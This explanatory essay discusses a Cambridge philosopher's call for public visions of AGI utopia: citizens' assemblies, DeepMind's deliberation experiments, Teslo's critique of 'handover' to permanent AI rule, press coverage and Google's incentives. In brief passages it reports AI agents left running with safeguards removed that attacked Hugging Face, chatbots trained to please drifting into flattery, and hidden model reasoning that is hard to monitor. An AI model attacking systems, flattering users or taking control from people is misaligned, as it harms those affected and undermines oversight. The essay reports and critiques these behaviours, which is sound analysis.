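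The study's huge sample doesn't make it representative. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal replies and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the American presidential election, which he won in a landslide. Anthropic heard from people who already used its product and were happy to talk to it. A translator who had lost her job and wanted nothing to do with AI would probably not have taken part.

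The question was also about what AI could do "for you", and private wishes don't together make a plan for society. Suppose 100 translators each wish to work twice as fast, and all get their wish. If demand for translation rises by half, 75 of them can do all the work, and the other 25 lose their jobs despite getting what they asked for. To learn whether people would accept that, someone has to show them the whole result and give them time to think about it.

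### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly does this with a small group. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population, then give them several days to question experts, discuss the options and vote. Smaller versions are often called citizens' juries.

In 2019, two British juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or somewhat less accurate but able to explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, the jurors generally chose accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important. A pollster who asked "Should AI explain its decisions?" would probably have got a simple yes and not learned that people's preferences depend on what the AI is used for.

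Deliberation can also include people from several countries. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online discussion about chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in each country accepted that chatbots could use people's past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Majorities also accepted chatbots that behave like humans, on much the same condition. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, so their answers couldn't settle whether Meta should build them.

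Thirty-six jurors can show which arguments persuade people who have heard both sides, but they are a poor measure of national opinion. The views of a random group that size could easily differ from the country's by 15 percentage points through chance. People who can spare five days may also differ from those who can't.

An assembly's power depends on whoever called it. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion much more widely. The government held a referendum the following year, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens unfiltered, but the government later dropped or weakened many of them. An AI company could ignore an assembly even more easily than a government could, because it doesn't need the members' votes.

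### Deliberation with help from AI

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and Google DeepMind has tested ways to help people reach fair decisions faster. The first used Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) compares it to asking a friend to cut a birthday cake without telling them which slice they will get.

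The researchers ran five studies with a total of 2,508 participants. In an online game, each participant gathered wood alongside three computer players. Some fields were full of trees and others had few. Participants chose between two principles for an AI assistant that could help the group. It could maximise the total harvest by working mostly in the dense fields, or it could help the players who were worse off. Half of the participants chose before they knew which field they would have.

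In a simplified version with invented numbers, two players have dense fields, two have sparse fields, and the assistant has ten hours of help to give. An hour adds six logs in a dense field and three in a sparse one. If the assistant maximises the total, the two players with dense fields gain 30 logs each. If it helps the worst off, the two with sparse fields gain 15 each. Someone with an equal chance of either field can expect 15 extra logs under the first principle and 7.5 under the second, so a purely selfish player should choose the first.

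Participants who didn't know their field consistently preferred to help the worst off, regardless of their politics or appetite for risk. The fact that risk appetite made no difference suggests they weren't only insuring themselves against a bad field. They were also especially likely to mention fairness when asked for their reasons. Participants who knew their field tended to choose whichever principle helped them. At the end, the researchers asked everyone to imagine playing again from a different field. Those who had first chosen without knowing their field were more likely to keep their principle when it would no longer benefit them.

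A veil can make people less selfish about dividing something, and they may stick to their choice even after learning that they will lose by it. That would be useful for deciding how to share the income from AGI. But the other players were computers, and the stakes were small. The participants also knew what each principle would do, and Gabriel and McKee acknowledge that real cases are often less clear. A veil can hide which job someone will have after AGI, but people still need to know how each option would affect the jobs. Someone must also decide whose positions people behind the veil might turn out to have. People who might find themselves living in another country, or in 2150, would probably choose differently from people who knew they would be British and alive now.

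The second experiment dealt with opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an AI mediator, which they named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with small groups on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person wrote down an opinion in private.
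2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the rankings to pick a winner.
4. People wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the mediator used them to produce a new one.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. When participants compared the AI's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, not professionals, so the test was not very hard. Group members often moved closer together after the discussion. The best statements followed the majority but took account of the minority's objections. The researchers got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen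 to resemble the UK population.

This kind of mediation can help people discover that they disagree less than they thought, but it can't make them choose when they really do disagree. All five members of a group might like the statement "Any change to the voting age should come with better civic education", but it wouldn't decide whether 16-year-olds can vote. The mediator also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

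Bowling Green, Kentucky, has since tried a related method. In early 2025, organisers asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part online, contributing about 4,000 ideas and voting on each other's more than a million times. A tool from Jigsaw, a Google unit, summarised the results. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. For example, people wanted more medical specialists nearby so they would not have to drive to Nashville.

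This may be the nearest thing so far to Cave's "visions of utopia" from the public. But the participants were self-selected, and nobody had to give up one idea to get another. The widespread agreement is encouraging but partly reflects the lack of trade-offs, since almost everyone likes the idea of a nearby heart specialist until it competes with a new school. If people used such tools to decide the rules for AI companies, they would want someone other than an AI company to run the tools, given the commercial interests involved.

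### Teslo on handing over control

The writer Ruxandra Teslo doubts that people will have much left to decide. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently, and who thought this was better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had learned that such views were not unusual there. Under this arrangement, which supporters call "handover", people would survive in comfort but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going.

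Teslo begins with much the same complaint as Cave. AI's makers warn that it could cause extinction, so she expected them to have a clearer account of the good future that justifies the risk. Instead, she found a supposedly happy ending that looked to her more like a dystopia. "It is difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world," she writes, and she can't see where most of humanity would have consented to it. She also finds no good answer to how people would remain useful to one another.

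Three weeks of conversations can't show how common this view is among people who build AI. But a prominent blogger, Scott Alexander, has defended it publicly. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure enough of its benevolence to do that.

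Her objection matters for Cave because handing over decisions could give people many plausible conditions for flourishing, including health, safety and free time. If he thinks people should go on deciding, he has to count self-government as one of the conditions, and accept that people may sometimes have to give up some of the others to keep it.

A defender of handover could reply that an AI that truly shared people's values would respect their wish to govern themselves. It would let a town run its own schools, even badly. The defender could add that one voter among 50 million has almost no control over a country's direction today, and that people with more money and time would have more control over their own lives. Much of this is convincing for private life. It is weaker for politics, because the AI could end the town's self-government, just as a dictator who permits free elections can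 cancel them.

A better reply is to delegate work without giving up authority. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates and judges decide cases, and they can change the law if they dislike the results. An AI system could run a country's hospitals in the same way, on a mandate that lapsed unless voters renewed it. That meets Teslo's point about consent and is compatible with a very optimistic picture of AGI.

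As with schools and AI tutors, voters could end the arrangement only if an alternative still existed. After thirty years there might be no doctors left who had ever made a diagnosis on their own, so the country would have to keep some wards run by human doctors. If the AI was the better doctor, the country would also have to tell patients in those wards that their treatment might be worse, and find enough people willing to accept it.

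## How was the essay received, and does its publisher matter?

The essay seems to have drawn little public comment, though the DeepMind Institute calls its pieces "conversation starters". News outlets that reported the institute's launch mostly ignored the essay, and no named critic appears to have answered it in the press since. People may have discussed it in newsletters, on forums or in seminars, which are harder to trace.

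### What the launch coverage picked out

Curi's launch-day article for Axios mentioned the essay only as "human flourishing", the last in a list of four topics, and did not name Cave. The article gave more room to international cooperation. Manyika said in an interview for the article that he didn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", since everybody will use the technology. The same difficulty applies to Cave's question about what people want from AGI, but nobody in the article made the connection.

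Other outlets had similar priorities. Constantin began with the launch and the directors' statement, then gave a separate section to Legg's remarks on slowing down releases. In France, 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026) summed up the launch as four very concrete essays on safety, standards and economic impact, which does not obviously cover Cave's essay on utopianism. In Ukrainian, *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) mentioned principles for human flourishing in a list, then described two of the other essays in detail.

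One of those was by Shah and Dragan, on keeping an AI system's reasoning readable. Newer designs can do more of their work in steps that people can't read. According to Сизов, their essay suggests limiting how much of this hidden step-by-step computation a model may do, or making developers show that a less readable system is just as easy to monitor.

The other was Hassabis's framework, which proposes a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition for releasing a model in the United States. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Hassabis added that governments and developers could tighten the scheme if the situation became serious enough, perhaps with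 a coordinated slowdown.

Proposals like these are easier to report than a call for visions of utopia because they give journalists more to follow up. A journalist can ask a rival company whether it would accept a 30-day review, and readers had an obvious reason to care about the answer in a month full of stories about AI agents attacking computer systems.

This coverage only weakly supports Cave's complaint that people concentrate on averting apocalypse and neglect what should come afterwards, because Hassabis would have received more attention than a Cambridge philosopher whatever either of them wrote about. Amodei's hopeful 2024 essay was widely read and debated, which suggests that the public will take an interest in good futures if the head of an AI company describes them. That is unlikely to reassure Cave, who wants the choice of future to belong to everybody.

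Besides the piece by Bratton and colleagues, the institute has since published essays including *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* and *The case for global benefit from AI*. Judging by their titles, none appears to be a reply to Cave. The directors promised that contributors would not always agree, and publishing an essay against utopianism would be an easy way to show that disagreement.

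### The wider debate about utopia and apocalypse

Three comments on the wider debate bear on Cave's case, although none is a review of his essay. Two responded to the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the third came out nine months before the essay.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd begins *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a Prospect article from late September, with a New York Times editorial that compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that society can restrain a dangerous invention "once it decides to". Mudd replies that people first have to recognise the danger, which is the difficult part. She borrows from Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. Most of us, for example, can picture the death of one child but not the death of everyone.

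Mudd thinks this gap affects the two sides of the AI debate unequally. Losing control of a superintelligence sounds abstract, a matter of probabilities and alignment failures, but the people speeding AI up have vivid hopes. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about uploading his brain, Elon Musk wants humanity to live on several planets, and the investor Marc Andreessen has written of becoming "technological supermen".

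This is almost the reverse of Cave's claim that "we need visions of utopia too". If Mudd is right, there are plenty of utopias, but people lack a clear idea of the disaster. Cave's research on fiction seems to count against her, since for a century films and novels have shown machines destroying humanity. But a film about robots with guns may not help anyone imagine how a real company could lose control of its system.

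Cave's best answer is that her examples come from three very rich men in one industry. A nurse or a retired bus driver probably wouldn't put brain uploading first. If there are too many utopias from Silicon Valley and too few from anyone else, Cave's appeal makes sense as long as the new visions come from other people.

Mudd also describes where the existing visions can lead, such as the claim in Andreessen's manifesto that hesitating over AI causes preventable deaths. That argument leaves out the risk that moving faster could kill everyone. Suppose moving faster would save a million lives a year through earlier cures, but would add one percentage point to the chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The added risk would mean 80 million deaths on average, as many as 80 years of delay. A utopian with any humility would have to consider both figures.

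In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation that companies will soon build AGI "baseless", so they think neither the utopia nor the apocalypse is likely. They criticize a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that superhuman AI will follow quickly. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that progress could stall for many reasons, such as hardware, data or a missing idea in cognitive science. They also ask why, if people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, the machines they build would know.

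On the last question, nobody at DeepMind could have written down the moves that beat Lee Se-dol, yet its engineers built a program that found them. Bottlenecks are a fair reason to doubt the 2028 date. But Hattiangadi and colleagues go from calling the prediction "highly uncertain" to calling the danger vanishingly small, and uncertainty doesn't justify that step. Their claim of "no evidence" is also too strong, because Amodei had already reported that AI was speeding up the development of its successors.

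Their argument about energy doesn't depend on AGI being far away. They cite forecasts that AI will account for 3 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase, while the world needs to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent before the decade ends to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. AI is a small part of that problem, since the other 97 per cent of consumption would remain without it. But it makes the target harder to meet, and companies defend the extra demand partly by promising that AGI will solve the climate crisis. A utopian agenda that counted the promised benefits and left out the emissions would support that defence.

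Hattiangadi and colleagues also object to saying that AI agents "went rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face. The authors hold OpenAI fully responsible because it had trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks without enough supervision. A similar objection applies to Cave's phrase "If AGI is to transform society". Companies, governments and customers will do most of the transforming, and a reader who forgets this may look for principles when it is more urgent to find out who made a decision.

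O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks companies benefit from the argument over superintelligence whichever side is winning. While people debate whether a future machine will kill everyone, they pay less attention to Amazon warehouses where software sets the pace and fires workers who fall behind, or to the badly paid people who look at violent images so that AI can learn to filter them. He thinks this distraction is deliberate, but his evidence mostly shows that companies benefit from it, not that anyone intended it. Some of the evidence also weakens his case. He says warnings of extinction help companies escape regulation, but he also complains that governments have aimed their most forceful rules at the largest models, which those same companies build.

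O'Sullivan also imagines better futures, and describes several that people have started to build, including Māori and First Nations organisations that govern data as a shared resource, and data trusts that workers control. He would give citizens' assemblies real authority over whether a town uses facial recognition, and put some computing power under public or cooperative ownership. These are close to what Erik Olin Wright called real utopias. O'Sullivan and Cave agree that the public should decide what technology is for, but O'Sullivan starts from harms that already exist and thinks that talking about AGI at all tends to obscure them.

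This disagreement predates these articles. Huxiu describes two camps in AI ethics that have long looked down on each other, one worried about extinction and the other about present injustices such as biased algorithms. Cave's earlier work on race and gender in AI shares much with the second camp, but he helps run an institute that includes many members of the first.

### What Google gains

A company building AGI benefits when serious people treat its arrival as settled and discuss only what to do with it. The DeepMind Institute describes itself as a platform for ideas "about a world with AGI", and the line introducing its launch essay begins "As we near AGI". Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI could write for the Institute, but would have to start by rejecting the premise that AGI is coming. O'Sullivan had warned that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether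 it should be built".

Huxiu puts annual spending on AI infrastructure at $670 billion and says the boom has concentrated power in a few technology companies. One essay can do little to justify that spending. But a thoughtful account of human flourishing from a Cambridge professor costs Google very little and makes AI development look more like a public purpose and less like a commercial race.

The collection could be biased even if Google never interferes with what anyone writes. Suppose twenty outside scholars offer essays to a company's platform. Ten are hopeful about AGI, ten want to prevent it, and the editors publish five of the hopeful ones. Each author has said what he or she believes, but readers get a lopsided picture. The institute's disclaimer could be true and still not address this kind of bias, which would come from the selection. The institute also advertises its essays as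 "Bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field", which makes it harder to separate the authors' views from the laboratory's.

Medical research shows how a sponsor's interest can matter without anyone lying. A 2017 Cochrane review found that manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions, although they were just as carefully run on most standard measures. Sponsors can influence results by choosing which questions to ask and what to compare a drug with.

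The institute has published too few essays to show any such pattern. Its first batch also included Hassabis's suggestion of a possible coordinated slowdown, which a platform devoted to promoting Google's products would probably have left out. But slowing down on the way to AGI is very different from refusing to build it, and an essay making Anthony Aguirre's case for refusal would be much stronger evidence of independence.

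Cave's background is a good reason not to treat the essay as advertising. He works for a university, not for Google, and he was studying people's hopes for intelligent machines years before the institute existed. He has also published books and written for the press, so he did not need the institute to reach readers.

The merit of an argument also doesn't depend on who publishes it. Cave's main claim is that if AGI is going to transform society, people should decide how, and any reader can examine that without trusting Google. But the directors also say they expect the remaining gaps in AI's abilities to close soon. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence for this, so they have to rely partly on the directors' word, and Google's commercial interest is a reason for caution.

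The publisher can still affect how people understand a sound argument. Cave's "if" leaves room for a society to decide that it wants no AGI, but readers are more likely to take it as "since" when the essay appears on a site about a world with AGI.

Readers can also fairly ask about money. A modest fee for an essay would be normal and prove nothing, but a large grant to Cave's centre would give readers more reason to be careful. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity, founded the centre with a £10 million grant, though university centres often have several funders. O'Sullivan claims that universities "desperate for industry funding" have set up AI safety centres that end up repeating the industry's story, but he names no centre, so his claim is not evidence about Cambridge. Cave's essay has an acknowledgements section, the usual place to disclose any support.

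A reader can also look for conclusions that would cost the publisher money. Public ownership of the most powerful systems, a heavy tax on the income from them, or a right for citizens to refuse them would all be expensive for Google. A utopian agenda without any such proposal might still be right, but its convenience for Google would be a reason for suspicion.

### DeepMind Ethics and Society

Google DeepMind has tried something similar before. In October 2017 it set up a research unit called DeepMind Ethics and Society to study matters such as fairness, the economic effects of AI and who should answer for its mistakes. The unit had a small staff and six unpaid outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom and James Manyika, who was then at the consultancy McKinsey and is now a director of the DeepMind Institute.

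The unit promised more than the institute does in its disclaimer. It said it would be open about which projects it funded, never try to influence the findings of research it commissioned, and disclose when it had funded outside researchers it published with. It also worked with the Royal Society of Arts on citizens' juries about automated decisions, in an attempt to give the public a say.

Within a few years the name had largely dropped out of use, and ethics seems to have become the work of the company's ordinary research teams. The effort still had some success. Huxiu reports that Iason Gabriel's team warned early on that users would treat fluent chatbots as people, and that training chatbots to please users would lead to flattery. Google now tells its models not to pretend to be human. Technical staff at DeepMind also use a framework by Gabriel that treats alignment as a relationship between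 an AI system, its users, its developers and society.

Gabriel's team could improve how a chatbot behaves, but its work didn't stop Google from abandoning the founders' ban on military use. Researchers inside a company can often win an argument about a product when the fix requires little of the company. They are much less likely to win one about strategy, such as Cave's question of what AGI should be for.

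Another DeepMind experiment was more independent but ended sooner. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of outsiders to review its health work, and the panel published annual reports that criticised the company in places. Although the reviewers were free to say what they liked, DeepMind wound the panel up after announcing in 2018 that Google would take over its main health team.

The DeepMind Institute has the same weakness, since Google could close it or change its editors at any time. That matters less for an essay than for a review panel, because Cave can publish elsewhere if the institute disappears and doesn't need Google's permission to develop his agenda. But if the institute became the main place where people discussed what they wanted from AGI, Google would help decide which visions of utopia they read.
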